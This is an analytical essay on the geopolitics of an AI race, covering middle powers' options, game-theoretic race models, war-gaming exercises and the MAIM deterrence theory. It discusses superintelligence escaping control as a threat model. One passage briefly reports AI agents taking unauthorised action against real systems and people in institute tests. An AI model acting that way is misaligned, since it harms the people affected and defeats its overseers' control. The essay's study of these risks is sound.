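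In Russia's best-known statement on AI, Vladimir Putin told students in September 2017 that whoever became the leader in AI would become the ruler of the world. He added that he didn't want anyone to have a monopoly, and that Russia would share its knowledge if it led. Nine years later, Russia has no developer near the frontier. Sberbank and Yandex build language models, but sanctions since 2022 have made advanced chips hard to get. In July 2026 Russia was among 29 states that founded the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai, according to Daily Sabah's *WAICO confronts Pax Silica* (2026). WAICO offers its members training and technical help, but does not yet have a budget mechanism. Russia's decision to join a Chinese-led body suggests that it expects to follow other countries in AI.

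Russia uses AI for narrower purposes. Mint's *British PM says warnings about AI must be heeded* reports that Burnham accused Russia and other states of using it to spread disinformation, and put the Kremlin's total spending on manipulating information at around £1.3 billion a year. Propaganda requires only a model that writes passable English, not the best one available.

### What the defence side says

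Governments write about AI differently when the subject is defence or supply chains. Britain's Strategic Defence Review of June 2025 promised a "digital targeting web" by 2027 to connect sensors and weapons. In November 2026 British and Norwegian ministers signed the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence*, which opens with better lives, growth and public services. It then sets out plans for Britain's Taskforce RAID and Norway's Defence Centre for Data and AI to look for weapons and other military systems they can develop and test together. Burnham had announced an AI defence partnership with the United States in September, according to Stan's *'Rise to this moment'* (2026).

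Japan, India, Britain and the UAE also signed the San Francisco Declaration in November, along with the United States and five others. They promised to act together against "economic coercion" and to stop the theft or smuggling of AI technologies that could threaten national security, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). All the signatories belong to Pax Silica, a supply-chain initiative that Jacob Helberg launched for the US government in December 2025. Helberg was one of the commissioners behind the Manhattan Project recommendation. India's government can therefore describe AI as a source of jobs to its own citizens while treating it as a matter of national security in agreements with other countries.

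The case for AI's military importance is strongest where armies already fight with it. *The Great AI Game* (Späth 2026), an analysis produced with Austria's defence ministry, describes how Ukrainian drones lock onto targets by themselves when jamming cuts the link to the pilot. More than 200 Ukrainian companies help make AI-powered drones, and in April 2026 the army took an enemy position using only unmanned machines. Israel's software helped its forces generate about 100 targets a day in Gaza, up from 50 a year, though this figure doesn't measure whether the targets were the right ones. Neither country has a company building frontier models, but both found AI important enough to rely on it in war.

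### Belief or lack of choice

These governments are warier of buying AI abroad than of buying office software, so they must see it as more than a way to do work more cheaply. The British and Norwegian ministers wanted secure computing at home, and a separate Chatham House paper on the AI industry describes a general push for self-reliance, even where it costs more or means using less mature products. Washington's decision in June 2026 to cut off foreign access to Anthropic's best models can only have encouraged this push.

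The other explanation is that these governments have no strategic option and so don't bring one up. Russia doesn't fit this explanation well, because Putin talked about ruling the world when he had no realistic means of leading in AI. Ukraine and Israel fit it even less, because they have military options that don't require a frontier company, and they both use and discuss them. But middle powers rarely discuss a decisive strategic advantage. Rendall and colleagues wrote in October that only Washington appeared to be spreading the story of a race to superintelligence.

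Governments' silence about superintelligence reveals little, because a finance minister who thinks it is nonsense will leave it out of a growth plan, and so will one who fears it but has nothing to propose. Their actions on dependence are more informative and suggest a belief that combines parts of both explanations. They expect AI to matter a great deal to their economies and armies, and they worry more about a supplier cutting them off than about the winner of an AI race ruling the world. Späth recommends a similar attitude. He thinks being first is decisive for the United States and China, but that other states can get good enough AI without building frontier models and should concentrate on choosing whom to depend on and on what terms.

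These governments' economic language also reflects their domestic priorities. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* notes that much of their domestic AI policy is about securing a fair share of the benefits, through skills, computing and models in local languages. Ministries of industry write most of these plans, and voters ask governments about jobs.

### Buying, building and blocking

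The cheapest option is to adopt foreign systems. Companies and researchers keep releasing open models that catch up with the frontier within months. Späth calls this the "rubber-band" dynamic and warns that it depends on the leading companies being unable to stop others from replicating their models. A country can reduce the risk of being cut off by using several suppliers. Japan, for example, rents American computing and frontier models, works with domestic firms such as SoftBank, and pays for Japanese-language models for government use. Using several suppliers takes expert staff and can make each of them suspicious. It also doesn't solve the economic problem, which is that a country has less to bargain with after American companies automate a large part of its economy, however well the software works.

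Building a rival to the American models would remove the dependence, but the best-known candidates, France's Mistral and Canada's Cohere, are both estimated to fall below the threshold for frontier models in California's law (10^26 computing operations in training). Britain had a leading laboratory in DeepMind until Google bought it in 2014, a sale Chatham House now counts as a major strategic loss. ECFR wants the EU to lead a club of middle powers that would share the costs and bet on other approaches, such as AI for robots. The usual precedent is Airbus, which European companies formed to compete with American aircraft makers, but Airbus had decades to catch up. Forethought, a research group that takes superintelligence seriously, advises middle powers not to try, and to build the factories, robots, batteries and chips that powerful AI will need instead.

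A few states control parts of the chip supply chain that the leaders in AI can't do without. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures the chips, and South Korea also has a critical role. In theory, any of the three states could slow down both superpowers. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* (2025), by Amadori and co-authors, argues that this would delay them by only a handful of years, until they built their own supply chains. That might be enough for a government that expects superintelligence in three years, but not for one that expects it in fifteen, which would use up its leverage and lose its best customers long before then. The Netherlands and Taiwan also rely on American protection, and ASML makes the light sources for its machines in California.

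The remaining way to restrain the countries leading in AI is for other governments to press them jointly. On 21 September 2026 the leaders of Norway and Finland published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) with 22 signatories, including Ursula von der Leyen for the European Commission and the foreign minister of the UAE. They asked for mandatory testing before companies deploy models, shared reports of serious incidents, and perhaps an international institution that could verify compliance and bring states together "when capability thresholds are crossed". The organisers chose not to ask for a slowdown or a pause, according to InfoCom's Greek-language report *22 χώρες ζητούν διεθνή εποπτεία της AI υπό ανθρώπινο έλεγχο* (2026). Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign. Burnham instead offered Britain as an "honest broker" and pointed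 out that it was America's closest ally, which may be why he did not sign a text Washington was bound to dislike.

Trump responded the next day, telling the General Assembly that the United States "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme" to control AI (Gulf News' *Trump at UN opposes global AI rules, calls them ‘globalist scheme’*). More leaders signed anyway, bringing the total to over 30 by the end of October. On 9 November, governments and leading AI companies pledged in Paris to test the most powerful models for dangerous abilities and to share warnings about serious incidents (Teige 2026, *Finland’s AI Safety Push*).

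Only 22% of the relevant provisions in the twenty middle-power jurisdictions are binding, and outside the EU none of them legally requires developers to have their models evaluated. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises an article by Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr, who propose that countries such as India, Japan and the EU members let companies sell in their combined markets only if the companies' models pass safety tests.

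People disagree about whether that would change the models. Companies rebuilt their systems to comply with European privacy law, and then had little reason to keep a version with weaker protections for other countries. But with AI, they could sell the same model everywhere and just write more paperwork for Europe. The opposing argument is that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models apply to the model itself, and a separate model for each market would be expensive. That argument seems right for tests of dangerous abilities, since a company that fixes a flaw for Europe would have little reason to leave it in elsewhere. Neither argument applies to a model that a company uses internally and never sells.

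### The Vassal's Wager

Amadori and co-authors call the last option the "Vassal's Wager". A middle power allies itself with one superpower and hopes it wins the race to superintelligence. The wager pays off only if the superpower wins, keeps control of what it has built, and avoids a major war with its rivals on the way. If, to use invented numbers, it has a 50% chance of winning, an 80% chance of then keeping control, and an 80% chance of also avoiding war, the chance of all three is 32%.

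Even then, the ally's only protection is the winner's goodwill. Allies can normally threaten to close a base, buy elsewhere or vote the other way. These threats would not worry a state with a decisive strategic advantage, so the ally would have no recourse if the winner wanted its territory or resources. If there is a 75% chance that the winner respects its allies' sovereignty, the ally's overall chance of a good outcome falls to 24%.

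The numbers make an alliance look like a worse bet than it is, because a neutral country would also suffer from a lost war or an uncontrolled superintelligence. An alliance mainly affects who wins and how the winner treats its friends. The low odds are an argument for stopping the race, and the paper does favour international coordination to prevent dangerous AI. A government that thinks nobody can stop the race might still reasonably choose a side.

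Forethought suggests that middle powers should say early what they want in return for their support, while the United States still needs allies to beat China. It mentions putting American data centres in places that would be easy to attack, so that Washington would have more to lose by breaking its word, but Washington would have to agree to leave its most valuable machines exposed. Forethought also wants middle powers to make sure that any future superintelligence will refuse to crush them. Such a refusal would answer the objection about recourse if outsiders could check what a model would do years later under its owner's orders, but nobody knows how to do that reliably.

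The UAE is the closest example, but its choice doesn't show that it expects a decisive winner. Access to American models and a share in the data-centre business are attractive even if AI is only a large industry. The UAE also hedges. Like Singapore and Australia, it signed both the Finnish and Norwegian call and the San Francisco Declaration. Kazakhstan and South Africa signed the call and helped found WAICO. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (Tran, 2026) studies South Korea, Singapore and India as "swing states" that delay decisions, align on some issues and not others, and try to mediate over norms. This approach suits governments that don't know which forecast is right, but it would become much harder if either superpower demanded exclusive loyalty.

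### Pressure on the two leaders

Some of these choices intensify the race. A state that supplies one side with money, electricity or minerals helps that side build faster and gives the other a reason to feel surrounded. The US government said that Pax Silica wasn't meant to isolate anyone, but when reporters asked about the San Francisco Declaration days before the Shenzhen summit, China's foreign ministry spokeswoman objected to "closed, exclusive groupings". This is a mild security dilemma, because the nine partners wanted secure supplies but China saw a club that excluded it.

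Middle powers can also benefit from the rivalry between Washington and Beijing. *Digital swing states*, an opinion article in the Hindustan Times, advises them to threaten to switch suppliers so that both superpowers offer better terms. The threat works only while each superpower cares about losing customers to the other, so a government that relies on it has little interest in easing the rivalry.

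Governments without frontier AI companies could lower the pressure to race by making a small lead less valuable. If hospitals, banks and armies around the world buy models that are good enough from several suppliers, a company that is three months ahead earns less from its lead. This wouldn't remove a military motive, but much of the money behind American AI is private and has to earn a return. Middle powers can also do technical work to support a deal between the two superpowers. Their institutes could test both sides' models and confirm what happened in an incident, and either superpower might trust a Singaporean laboratory more than its rival's. So far, most such institutes can only observe. Britain's institute recorded 19 cases of AI agents taking unauthorised action against real systems and people in ten test runs, and the twenty-jurisdiction study found that almost no evaluation body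 has the power to act on what it finds.

The middle powers have not yet tried anything that would require much sacrifice. The Dutch prime minister signed the call for control of frontier AI in September, and his country is home to the only company that makes the machines needed to print the most advanced chips. But neither he nor the other signatories attached a penalty for ignoring the call.

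## Game models and simulation exercises of an AI race

Whether there is an AI race depends mainly on the US and Chinese governments, because other governments can do little to restrain them. Each has to guess what the other will do. Game theory is the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. It can show which beliefs about AI would make racing a sensible choice, but not how powerful AI will be. Researchers have also run simulation exercises in which people play the governments.

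### One choice under three beliefs

Suppose that two governments decide at the same moment whether to race for advanced AI or hold back, and that a number measures how good each result is for them. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) If both hold back, each gets 10. If either races, there may be a catastrophe, which costs both of them 100. Otherwise there is a winner, who gains V, and a loser, who loses L. A lone racer always wins if there is no catastrophe, and two racers each win half the time. If q is the chance of catastrophe when one government races and p is the chance when both do, a government can expect:

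- (1 − q)V − 100q if it races alone
- −(1 − q)L − 100q if it holds back while its rival races
- (1 − p)(V − L)/2 − 100p if both race

A government that sees AI as automated labour expects a modest prize for winning, say V = 12, and a small loss from coming second, say L = 2, because it can copy the winner. If catastrophe has a payoff of −100 and a probability of 5% with one racer and 10% with two, the expected payoff from racing alone is 0.95 × 12 − 0.05 × 100 = 6.4, which is less than the 10 from mutual restraint. A government that sees AI as strategic power might put both V and L at 60, which raises the expected payoff from racing alone to 52 at the same risks. If it also fears losing control of what it builds, and puts the risks at 50% and 60%, that payoff falls to −20.

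| What both governments believe | Both hold back | Race alone | Hold back while the rival races | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI is automated labour | 10 | 6.4 | −6.9 | −5.5 |
| AI is strategic power | 10 | 52 | −62 | −10 |
| AI is strategic power and may escape control | 10 | −20 | −80 | −60 |

Under the plain strategic-power view, the governments are in a prisoner's dilemma. Whatever the other does, each does better by racing, so both race and end up with −10, although both could have had 10 by holding back. Under the other two beliefs they are in a trust dilemma, where each prefers to hold back as long as the other does. Under all three beliefs, though, each does better to race if the other races.

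How much a government must trust its rival before holding back depends on how much it would lose from each mistake. Under the labour view, it loses 3.6 points by racing against a rival that holds back and 1.4 by holding back against a rival that races. Holding back is therefore the better choice if the government thinks there is more than a 28% chance that its rival will too (1.4 / (3.6 + 1.4)). If it fears losing control, it needs to be more than 40% sure. Under the plain strategic-power view, racing is the better choice even if the government is certain that its rival will hold back.

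A government can prefer racing without expecting world domination. At a 5% risk of catastrophe, racing alone beats mutual restraint once the prize exceeds about 16, not far above the 12 in the labour case. The risk has to be much higher to make restraint preferable again. With a prize of 60, the risk from a lone racer must exceed about 31%, which is above even the top of Dario Amodei's range, 25%.

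The two governments may also hold different views of AI. A government with the strategic-power view races whatever its rival does, and the rival then does better to race too, even if it sees AI only as cheap labour. False beliefs about the other side can also cause a race. A government with the labour view will race if it thinks its rival is more than 72% likely to do so, so two such governments could end up racing because each has misread the other.

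### How much safety to give up

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the model that later work on AI races usually starts from. In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and none can stay out of the race. Each team has a random level of capability between 0 and a maximum μ, and then chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, capability minus safety, builds its AI first. That AI works as intended with probability s, and otherwise causes a disaster.

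A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't mind who succeeds, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Enmity is the part of the model closest to the difference between the two views of AI. Officials who expect the benefits of a foreign breakthrough to reach their own country have low enmity in this sense, however much they dislike the foreign government. Those who expect the winner to dominate them have an enmity near 1.

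Armstrong and his co-authors then look for an equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team gains by departing alone. Suppose that nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. If there are n teams and one of them cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of letting a rival win is worth se, so the cut gains the team εse/μ. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case the cut has added ε to the chance of disaster, which costs ε/n. The gain and the cost balance when

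s = μ/(en),

or at complete safety if μ/(en) is greater than 1.

With two teams, full enmity and μ = 1, safety is 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%. Five teams raise the chance of disaster to 80%. With two teams and half the enmity, the formula gives complete safety and no chance of disaster. Racing also becomes safer when capability counts for more (a higher μ), because a team then gains less by reducing safety.

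Knowing about capabilities makes the race more dangerous, which surprised the researchers. With two teams, full enmity and μ = 1, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to about 67%, whether each team learns only its own capability or everyone's. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble. A leader that sees a close rival has to cut its own safety until the rival no longer gains from overtaking it by being even more reckless. When all capabilities are known, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by the level of enmity, e, so a narrow lead leaves almost no room for caution. This supports Aschenbrenner's wish for a comfortable lead, but only for the country that has one.

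Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams merge, share discoveries or agree on common aims. Each remedy works by reducing the number of teams or the enmity between them. The model can't show when a government would decline to enter the race, because every team in it has already entered.

### When a country speeds up

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for RAND, ask whether a country would speed up AGI development at all. Two countries each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one with less effort to reduce risks. Exactly one will develop AGI, and it receives a payoff of A. The other receives B, the benefit of adopting AGI after its rival has developed it.

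At equal speed each country has a 50% chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x. If either accelerates, both bear a cost c, which covers misuse, loss of control and conflict between great powers. A country whose rival keeps to the baseline pace therefore gains by accelerating if

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

The left side is the extra chance of being first, multiplied by how much better it is to be first than second. If this product exceeds the cost, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma and both accelerate. If the cost is greater, they are in a coordination game, also called a trust dilemma here. In either case, a country does better to accelerate if its rival does, because both will bear the cost anyway.

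The incentive to race depends on how much more the winner gets than the second country, not on the value of AGI to the winner alone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that A = 100, x = 0.2 and c = 10. If the gains spread widely enough that the second country gets 80, accelerating brings 0.3 × 20 = 6, which is less than c, so restraint can hold. If the second country gets only 20, accelerating brings 0.3 × 80 = 24, which is more than c, so both countries race even though A is unchanged. Even an enormous gain, such as a cure for cancer developed abroad, is no reason to race if everyone shares in it.

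Abraham and her co-authors also extend the game over many rounds, with some chance of AGI in each. Until AGI arrives, the countries earn returns from ordinary AI products. In the simpler version, each country keeps the same pace throughout, and restraint holds if careful development earns sufficiently more than rushing ahead alone. In the example where accelerating brings 24 and costs 10, the net temptation to accelerate is 14. If AGI has a 50% chance of arriving in each round, careful development has to earn at least 14 more per round than rushing ahead alone. With a 5% chance, 0.7 more per round is enough, because the countries expect to collect those returns for many more rounds. Officials who think AGI is decades away therefore have less reason to race, even if they expect the same prize.

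But this assumes that careful development earns more, and a country that accelerates might well have better products to sell in the meantime. In a more complex version, each country threatens to accelerate permanently if the other accelerates even once. This threat can sustain restraint when AGI is probably far off and mutual caution brings higher returns than a mutual race. It works only if each country can find out what the other is doing, so Abraham and colleagues strongly emphasise verification.

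The researchers call the model "mathematically neutral", and it is neutral about whether racing is right. Nobody can measure A, B or c, so the model is mainly useful for identifying what governments should be arguing about. The researchers name several assumptions that might change the result, including that the two countries perceive the risks and rewards in the same way and that the catastrophic cost does not depend on the size of the prize.

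### When the prize is also the danger

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that what makes a race to superintelligence worth winning also makes it dangerous. The case for racing assumes that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and care about survival above all. Katzke and Futerman don't defend these assumptions, but ask what else would follow from them.

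A country could gain a decisive advantage only if AI improved extremely fast, because other countries could keep up with gradual improvement. Fast improvement would leave researchers little time to work out how to control each new system, and methods that worked on one might fail on the next. A system that escaped control would, by assumption, be stronger than any army. Even if the system stayed under control, the few people in charge of it would have the same advantage over their own legislature and courts as over foreign enemies, which would make a successful coup far more likely. The country's rivals would also have a reason to attack the project before it was finished.

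Katzke and Futerman conclude that governments face a trust dilemma. In their illustration, mutual restraint gives each side 10 and a race gives each side 1. Their published table seems to swap the other two payoffs, because the argument requires the lone racer to get 2 and the government that held back to get 0. With these payoffs, a government should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will hold back is more than one in nine.

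The inequality in the RAND report shows how its analysis differs from Katzke and Futerman's. If the danger c is fixed, a large enough advantage to being first always produces a prisoner's dilemma. If the danger instead grows in proportion to that advantage, so that c = k(A − B), the advantage cancels out, and the countries race only if 0.5 − x is greater than k, however large the advantage is. Katzke and Futerman's conclusion therefore requires the danger to grow steeply enough with the advantage. They give good reasons to expect that it grows, but they don't establish how steeply, because they decline to estimate how likely a loss of control is.

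*The Manhattan Trap* also considers a more demanding kind of restraint than the RAND model does. In the RAND model, AGI arrives anyway, and a careful country still has a 50% chance of coming second. In *The Manhattan Trap*, restraint means that nobody builds superintelligence, so nobody loses. This makes a great difference to a government that cares only about survival. Suppose it values winning no more than mutual restraint (V = 10) but would still lose 60 by coming second. Even at the low risks of 5% and 10%, racing alone yields only 4.5, compared with 10 from mutual restraint, so the government would rather hold back.

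Such a government, however, would need to be about 84% sure that its rival will hold back before doing so itself, because its payoff is −62 if it holds back while the rival races, compared with −32.5 if both race. Katzke and Futerman are more optimistic. They argue that checks on an agreement could be far from perfect, because mutual restraint is so much better than a mutual race. But the trust a government needs depends on how much it would lose by holding back alone, compared with racing when its rival would have held back. A government that is terrified of coming second therefore needs good checks, even if it has no wish to win.

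Their case that good checks are possible is stronger. They admit that arms control for AI in general would probably fail, because civilian and military systems are so alike and inspectors would learn too many secrets. A project to build superintelligence should be easier to recognise, because it would need the very largest data centres, which other countries can observe from outside. It would become harder to recognise if developers learned to spread the work over many smaller sites or needed far fewer chips.

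### Slowing down and speeding up

Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who later wrote with Rendall about the "triple risk" of a race, argue in *Against Racing to AGI* (2025) that racing isn't in the interest of even a powerful country. They think a race would make catastrophe considerably more likely, partly by destabilising nuclear deterrence and partly by leaving safety researchers too little time. They also doubt that winning would let a country dominate the losers completely. They argue that cooperation, perhaps with carefully designed deterrence, would bring most of the benefits of racing at much less risk.

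Together, the first two claims make a stronger case against racing than either does by itself. In the worked example, racing alone has a payoff of 52 under the strategic-power view. Halving the prize lowers that to 23.5, and raising the risk from a lone racer from 5% to 20% lowers it to 28, but both are still well above the payoff of 10 from restraint. With both changes, the payoff from racing alone falls to 4. An official could therefore reject the case for racing without believing that catastrophe is likely or that the prize is an illusion. But neither claim gives a government a reason for restraint if it is sure its rival is already racing. For that government, the case against racing depends on whether cooperation is still possible.

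In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers, the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that moving faster could make the world safer. She thinks countries get into crises mainly because they misjudge each other's abilities and intentions, as the United States and the Soviet Union repeatedly did between 1945 and 1962. AI makes misjudgement more likely because progress is hidden in code and private data centres, whereas spies and satellites could count missiles. Kreps expects AGI to take 15 to 30 years, and she thinks the most dangerous time is the wait beforehand, when nobody knows how far anyone else has got.

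Getting through that period quickly would shorten the danger. Kreps also thinks AGI could help afterwards, for example by simulating the effects of a blockade or sanctions to help governments foresee how others would react. She doesn't want a secret race. Rivals would need to see enough of each other's test results and training scale to follow what was happening. She acknowledges that openness is itself a prisoner's dilemma, because a country that reveals its progress may fall behind one that hides it.

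That condition is hardest to meet when governments hold the strategic-power view, which is also when they are most likely to hurry. Openness might not reduce every danger either, because in *Racing to the Precipice* teams that know each other's capabilities take more risks. Kreps worries about wars that begin with a misjudgement. Publishing test results could make those wars less likely but increase the risk the paper models, which is accidents caused by shortcuts on safety.

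Miles Brundage, writing in the same collection, gives evidence of shortcuts. He reports that AI companies now typically give outside testers between a few days and a few weeks with a new model, whereas two years earlier companies sometimes held back a finished model for many months. He attributes some of the change to better testing procedures and some to tighter competition. The safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all allow the company to relax its safeguards if others do. This evidence is about companies rather than governments, but it describes things that have already happened. The AGI that calms a crisis is still hypothetical, so Kreps's case for speed is weaker than the case for openness.

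### What players do

*Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) reports on 43 games of the exercise Intelligence Rising, played between September 2020 and July 2024. Four teams represent the American and Chinese governments and two technology companies, such as Alphabet and Tencent. In each two-year turn, a team chooses up to two policies and allocates its research effort without knowing what the others have chosen, and it can keep its own choices secret. Teams also have budgets and stocks of military, cyber and diplomatic power. If a team reaches the most advanced AI in the game, a roll of the dice usually helps to decide whether that AI is safe.

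Most games had 8 to 12 players, but five games at conferences had 20 to 60. The players included company staff, students and people from think tanks. At least 39 games had some players with expertise or training in AI. Nearly half the games took place in Britain. All five conferences were run by the effective altruism movement, and many of its members already worry about AI risks.

Races were common. Companies raced each other, and in most games governments also raced by funding or backing them. Teams often stole each other's research. In what the researchers call "quite a few" games, the side that was behind attacked to stop the side that was ahead. In negotiations near the end, the two governments usually failed to agree on terms. In the few games where teams agreed to slow down or develop the most advanced AI jointly, someone often cheated. The best results came when players recognised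 the danger early, built trust over several turns and agreed on serious checks.

No team delayed using its most advanced AI because of imminent safety concerns, even though the facilitators explicitly offered that choice in almost every game. Many of the players knew about the risks, and some had spent the game warning the others about them. The teams' choices fit the worked example, in which a government that badly fears losing control still does better to race if its rival is racing.

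It may also have happened because the players were in a game. The sessions lasted less than five hours on average, and everyone knew they would soon end. Abraham and colleagues point out that when players repeat a prisoner's dilemma a known number of times, rational players cheat from the start. Nobody can punish cheating in the last round, so players cheat then, which leaves them no reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the first. Real governments don't know which round is the last. Players who gamble with humanity's survival in a game also face no real danger, and might enjoy seeing the outcome.

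The study is based on the memories and notes of three facilitators, who also designed the game and wrote the paper. They filled in a report form for only 17 of the 43 games, which is partly why the findings are given as "often" and "most" rather than as counts. They also decided during play whether many of the players' moves succeeded. Gruetzemacher and colleagues admit most of these weaknesses and say the designers may have pushed the stories in particular directions.

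RAND's exercises involve people closer to power. In its "Day After AGI" games, participants act as the Principals Committee, the cabinet members and senior officials who advise an American president on national security. A facilitator playing the National Security Adviser leads them through a crisis, and they work out what it means and recommend a response. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), a report on a scenario called Two Moonshots, describes this format.

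Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in another *Infinite Potential* report, describe four runs of a scenario called Robot Insurgency. Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026), in a third report in the series, describe ten exercises in which an AI-designed virus is accidentally released and causes a pandemic. The exercises had 119 participants, including senior government officials. Rich Girven of RAND has counted 52 runs of nine scenarios in about a year, with more than 1,400 hours of play. Each run takes two hours, so this equals about 700 player places, or 13 to 14 per run. RAND has since reported hundreds of simulations.

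These numbers show how widely RAND has used the format. They can't be used to estimate how often a government would race, because the exercises weren't designed to measure that. RAND runs the exercises to prepare policymakers for crises and to test possible responses. Because the players deliberate as American officials, the exercises can reveal gaps in American plans but are a poor guide to how two governments with different beliefs would react to each other.

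Neither programme tests whether beliefs about the prize affect the decision to race. Intelligence Rising builds the prize into its rules, since every team has victory conditions and can reach AI that transforms society. Its designers also made AI progress faster than they expected it to be in reality, so that players would take rapid change seriously. Players brought their own opinions, but the researchers did not give different groups different beliefs and compare how they played. RAND's scenarios likewise present each crisis as a step towards transformative AI, so a player who expects AI to be merely useful office software has to set that view aside to take part.

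Real officials also work under conditions that a game leaves out. They answer to voters or party superiors, their agencies argue for months, and they can ask for more intelligence before deciding. Players have a few hours and a short briefing. The facilitators of Intelligence Rising noticed that their players, mostly Europeans and Americans, were much more comfortable playing Western governments and companies than Chinese ones. Players usually made China at least as careful about safety as the United States, but this shows how Western players imagine Beijing, and Chinese officials might play the part quite differently.

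Games can still reveal moves that a model leaves out, such as stealing the leader's research on the last turn, and show that people who understand the risks may race anyway. Testing the effect of beliefs would take a different design. Researchers could tell half the groups that rivals copy every breakthrough within months and the other half that the leader stays ahead for good, keeping everything else the same. If the second half raced much more often, that would be evidence that the perceived prize affects decisions to race, at least among people playing the role of governments.

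## Whether a state would attack to stop a rival's AI programme

Players of Intelligence Rising could attack the side that was ahead without risking anything, but a real government needs more than a motive. Karl Mueller of RAND, writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, describes two steps from an AI race to war. First, the race must give leaders a new reason to use force. Then they must decide that force would work and that they could bear the consequences. Most discussion of AI and war is about the first step. But a government might greatly fear a rival's AI and still do nothing, because the rival has nuclear weapons or because it doesn't know which building to hit.

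### Promises that nobody can enforce

War destroys things that both sides want, so two governments should usually be able to find a settlement that each prefers to fighting. The political scientist Robert Powell argued in 2006 that many wars start because of a commitment problem, in which a settlement depends on a promise that one side will later have no reason to keep. A rising state may sincerely promise not to use its future strength against a rival, but the rival knows that nobody can hold the state to that promise once it is strong. The rival may therefore fight while it still has a chance, even though both would have done better under the promised settlement.

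Superintelligence would be an extreme case. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney considers how the United States might convince China that it would never use a decisive advantage to overthrow the Communist Party. The United States could instruct its models not to help overthrow foreign governments, and to block any attempt to build a model without this rule. But it may not want to restrict itself that much, and Delaney doubats that anything it did beforehand would bind it afterwards, when other countries could no longer put pressure on it. Rendall and colleagues mention that AGI might itself help countries make binding commitments. However, this help would not be available until the technology that causes the fear had arrived.

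Some simplified arithmetic shows when a declining state would rather fight. Suppose that two states divide something worth 1 every year, such as territory or influence. A war would settle the division for good. The declining state would win everything with probability w, and the damage would cost it c a year. It values each year at d times the year before. Fighting now is worth

(w − c) / (1 − d).

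If the state waits, the most its rival can offer this year is everything, which is worth 1. From next year its chance of winning a war is w′, and the rival has no reason to concede more than the state could get by fighting then. Waiting is therefore worth at most

1 + d · max(0, w′ − c) / (1 − d).

If d = 0.9, w = 0.5 and c = 0.2, fighting is worth 3.0. The numbers in this example are invented. If AI is a source of cheap labour, the rival's economy might grow at 10% a year while the declining state's grows at 3%. If the chance of winning follows relative economic size, the declining state's chance falls from 50% to about 48% in a year. Waiting is worth 3.52, so the state doesn't attack. The same comparison favours waiting every year for the next ten and a half years, by which time the rival's economy is twice as large and the state's chance of winning has fallen to a third.

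If a breakthrough will instead cut the chance to 5% within a year, waiting is worth only 1.0 and the state attacks. The break-even point is about 42%, so a loss of eight percentage points in a single year is enough to make the state attack. The speed of the shift matters more than its eventual size. This is a good reason to expect officials who see AI as automated labour to leave a rival's data centres alone, even if they think AI will make the rival much richer.

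If heavy retaliation raises c to 0.45, fighting is worth 0.5 and waiting is worth 1, so the state now waits, even though it expects to lose nearly everything. But the formula sets the value of the worst possible future at zero, as if a defeated country lost only its share. Leaders who fear for their country's survival would put that value below zero. Suppose that subjugation is worth −L a year, whether it follows a lost war or a rival's breakthrough. With c still at 0.45, fighting is worth 0.5 − 5L and waiting 1 − 9L, so the state attacks if L is more than 0.125.

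| What the declining state expects | Attack now | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Slow shift (w′ = 0.48), c = 0.2 | 3.0 | 3.52 |
| Decisive shift (w′ = 0.05), c = 0.2 | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| Decisive shift, heavy retaliation (c = 0.45) | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| The same, with fear of subjugation (L = 0.2) | −0.5 | −0.8 |
| The same fear, with nuclear retaliation (c = 1.5) | −11 | −0.8 |

In the last row, which represents nuclear war, each year's losses would exceed the value of everything the two states are dividing, so attacking is better only if L exceeds 2.75. Fear for national survival has to be extraordinary to outweigh a nuclear war, though it can easily outweigh conventional retaliation.

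The arithmetic is based on an all-out war, but a government has options that put less at risk. Mueller notes that when a government would lose almost nothing by attacking, it has little reason not to try, however small the chance of success.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The best-known theory of how states would stop each other's AI programmes depends on sabotage being easy. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls this theory Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear stalemate of mutual assured destruction. Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the AI data company Scale AI.

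Hendrycks and his co-authors argue that a government close to building superintelligence threatens its rivals whether or not it can control the system. In their view, rivals will therefore disable the project before it is finished, and because every government can foresee this, none will dare to make an open bid for dominance. They claim that the superpowers are already in this position, without any treaty.

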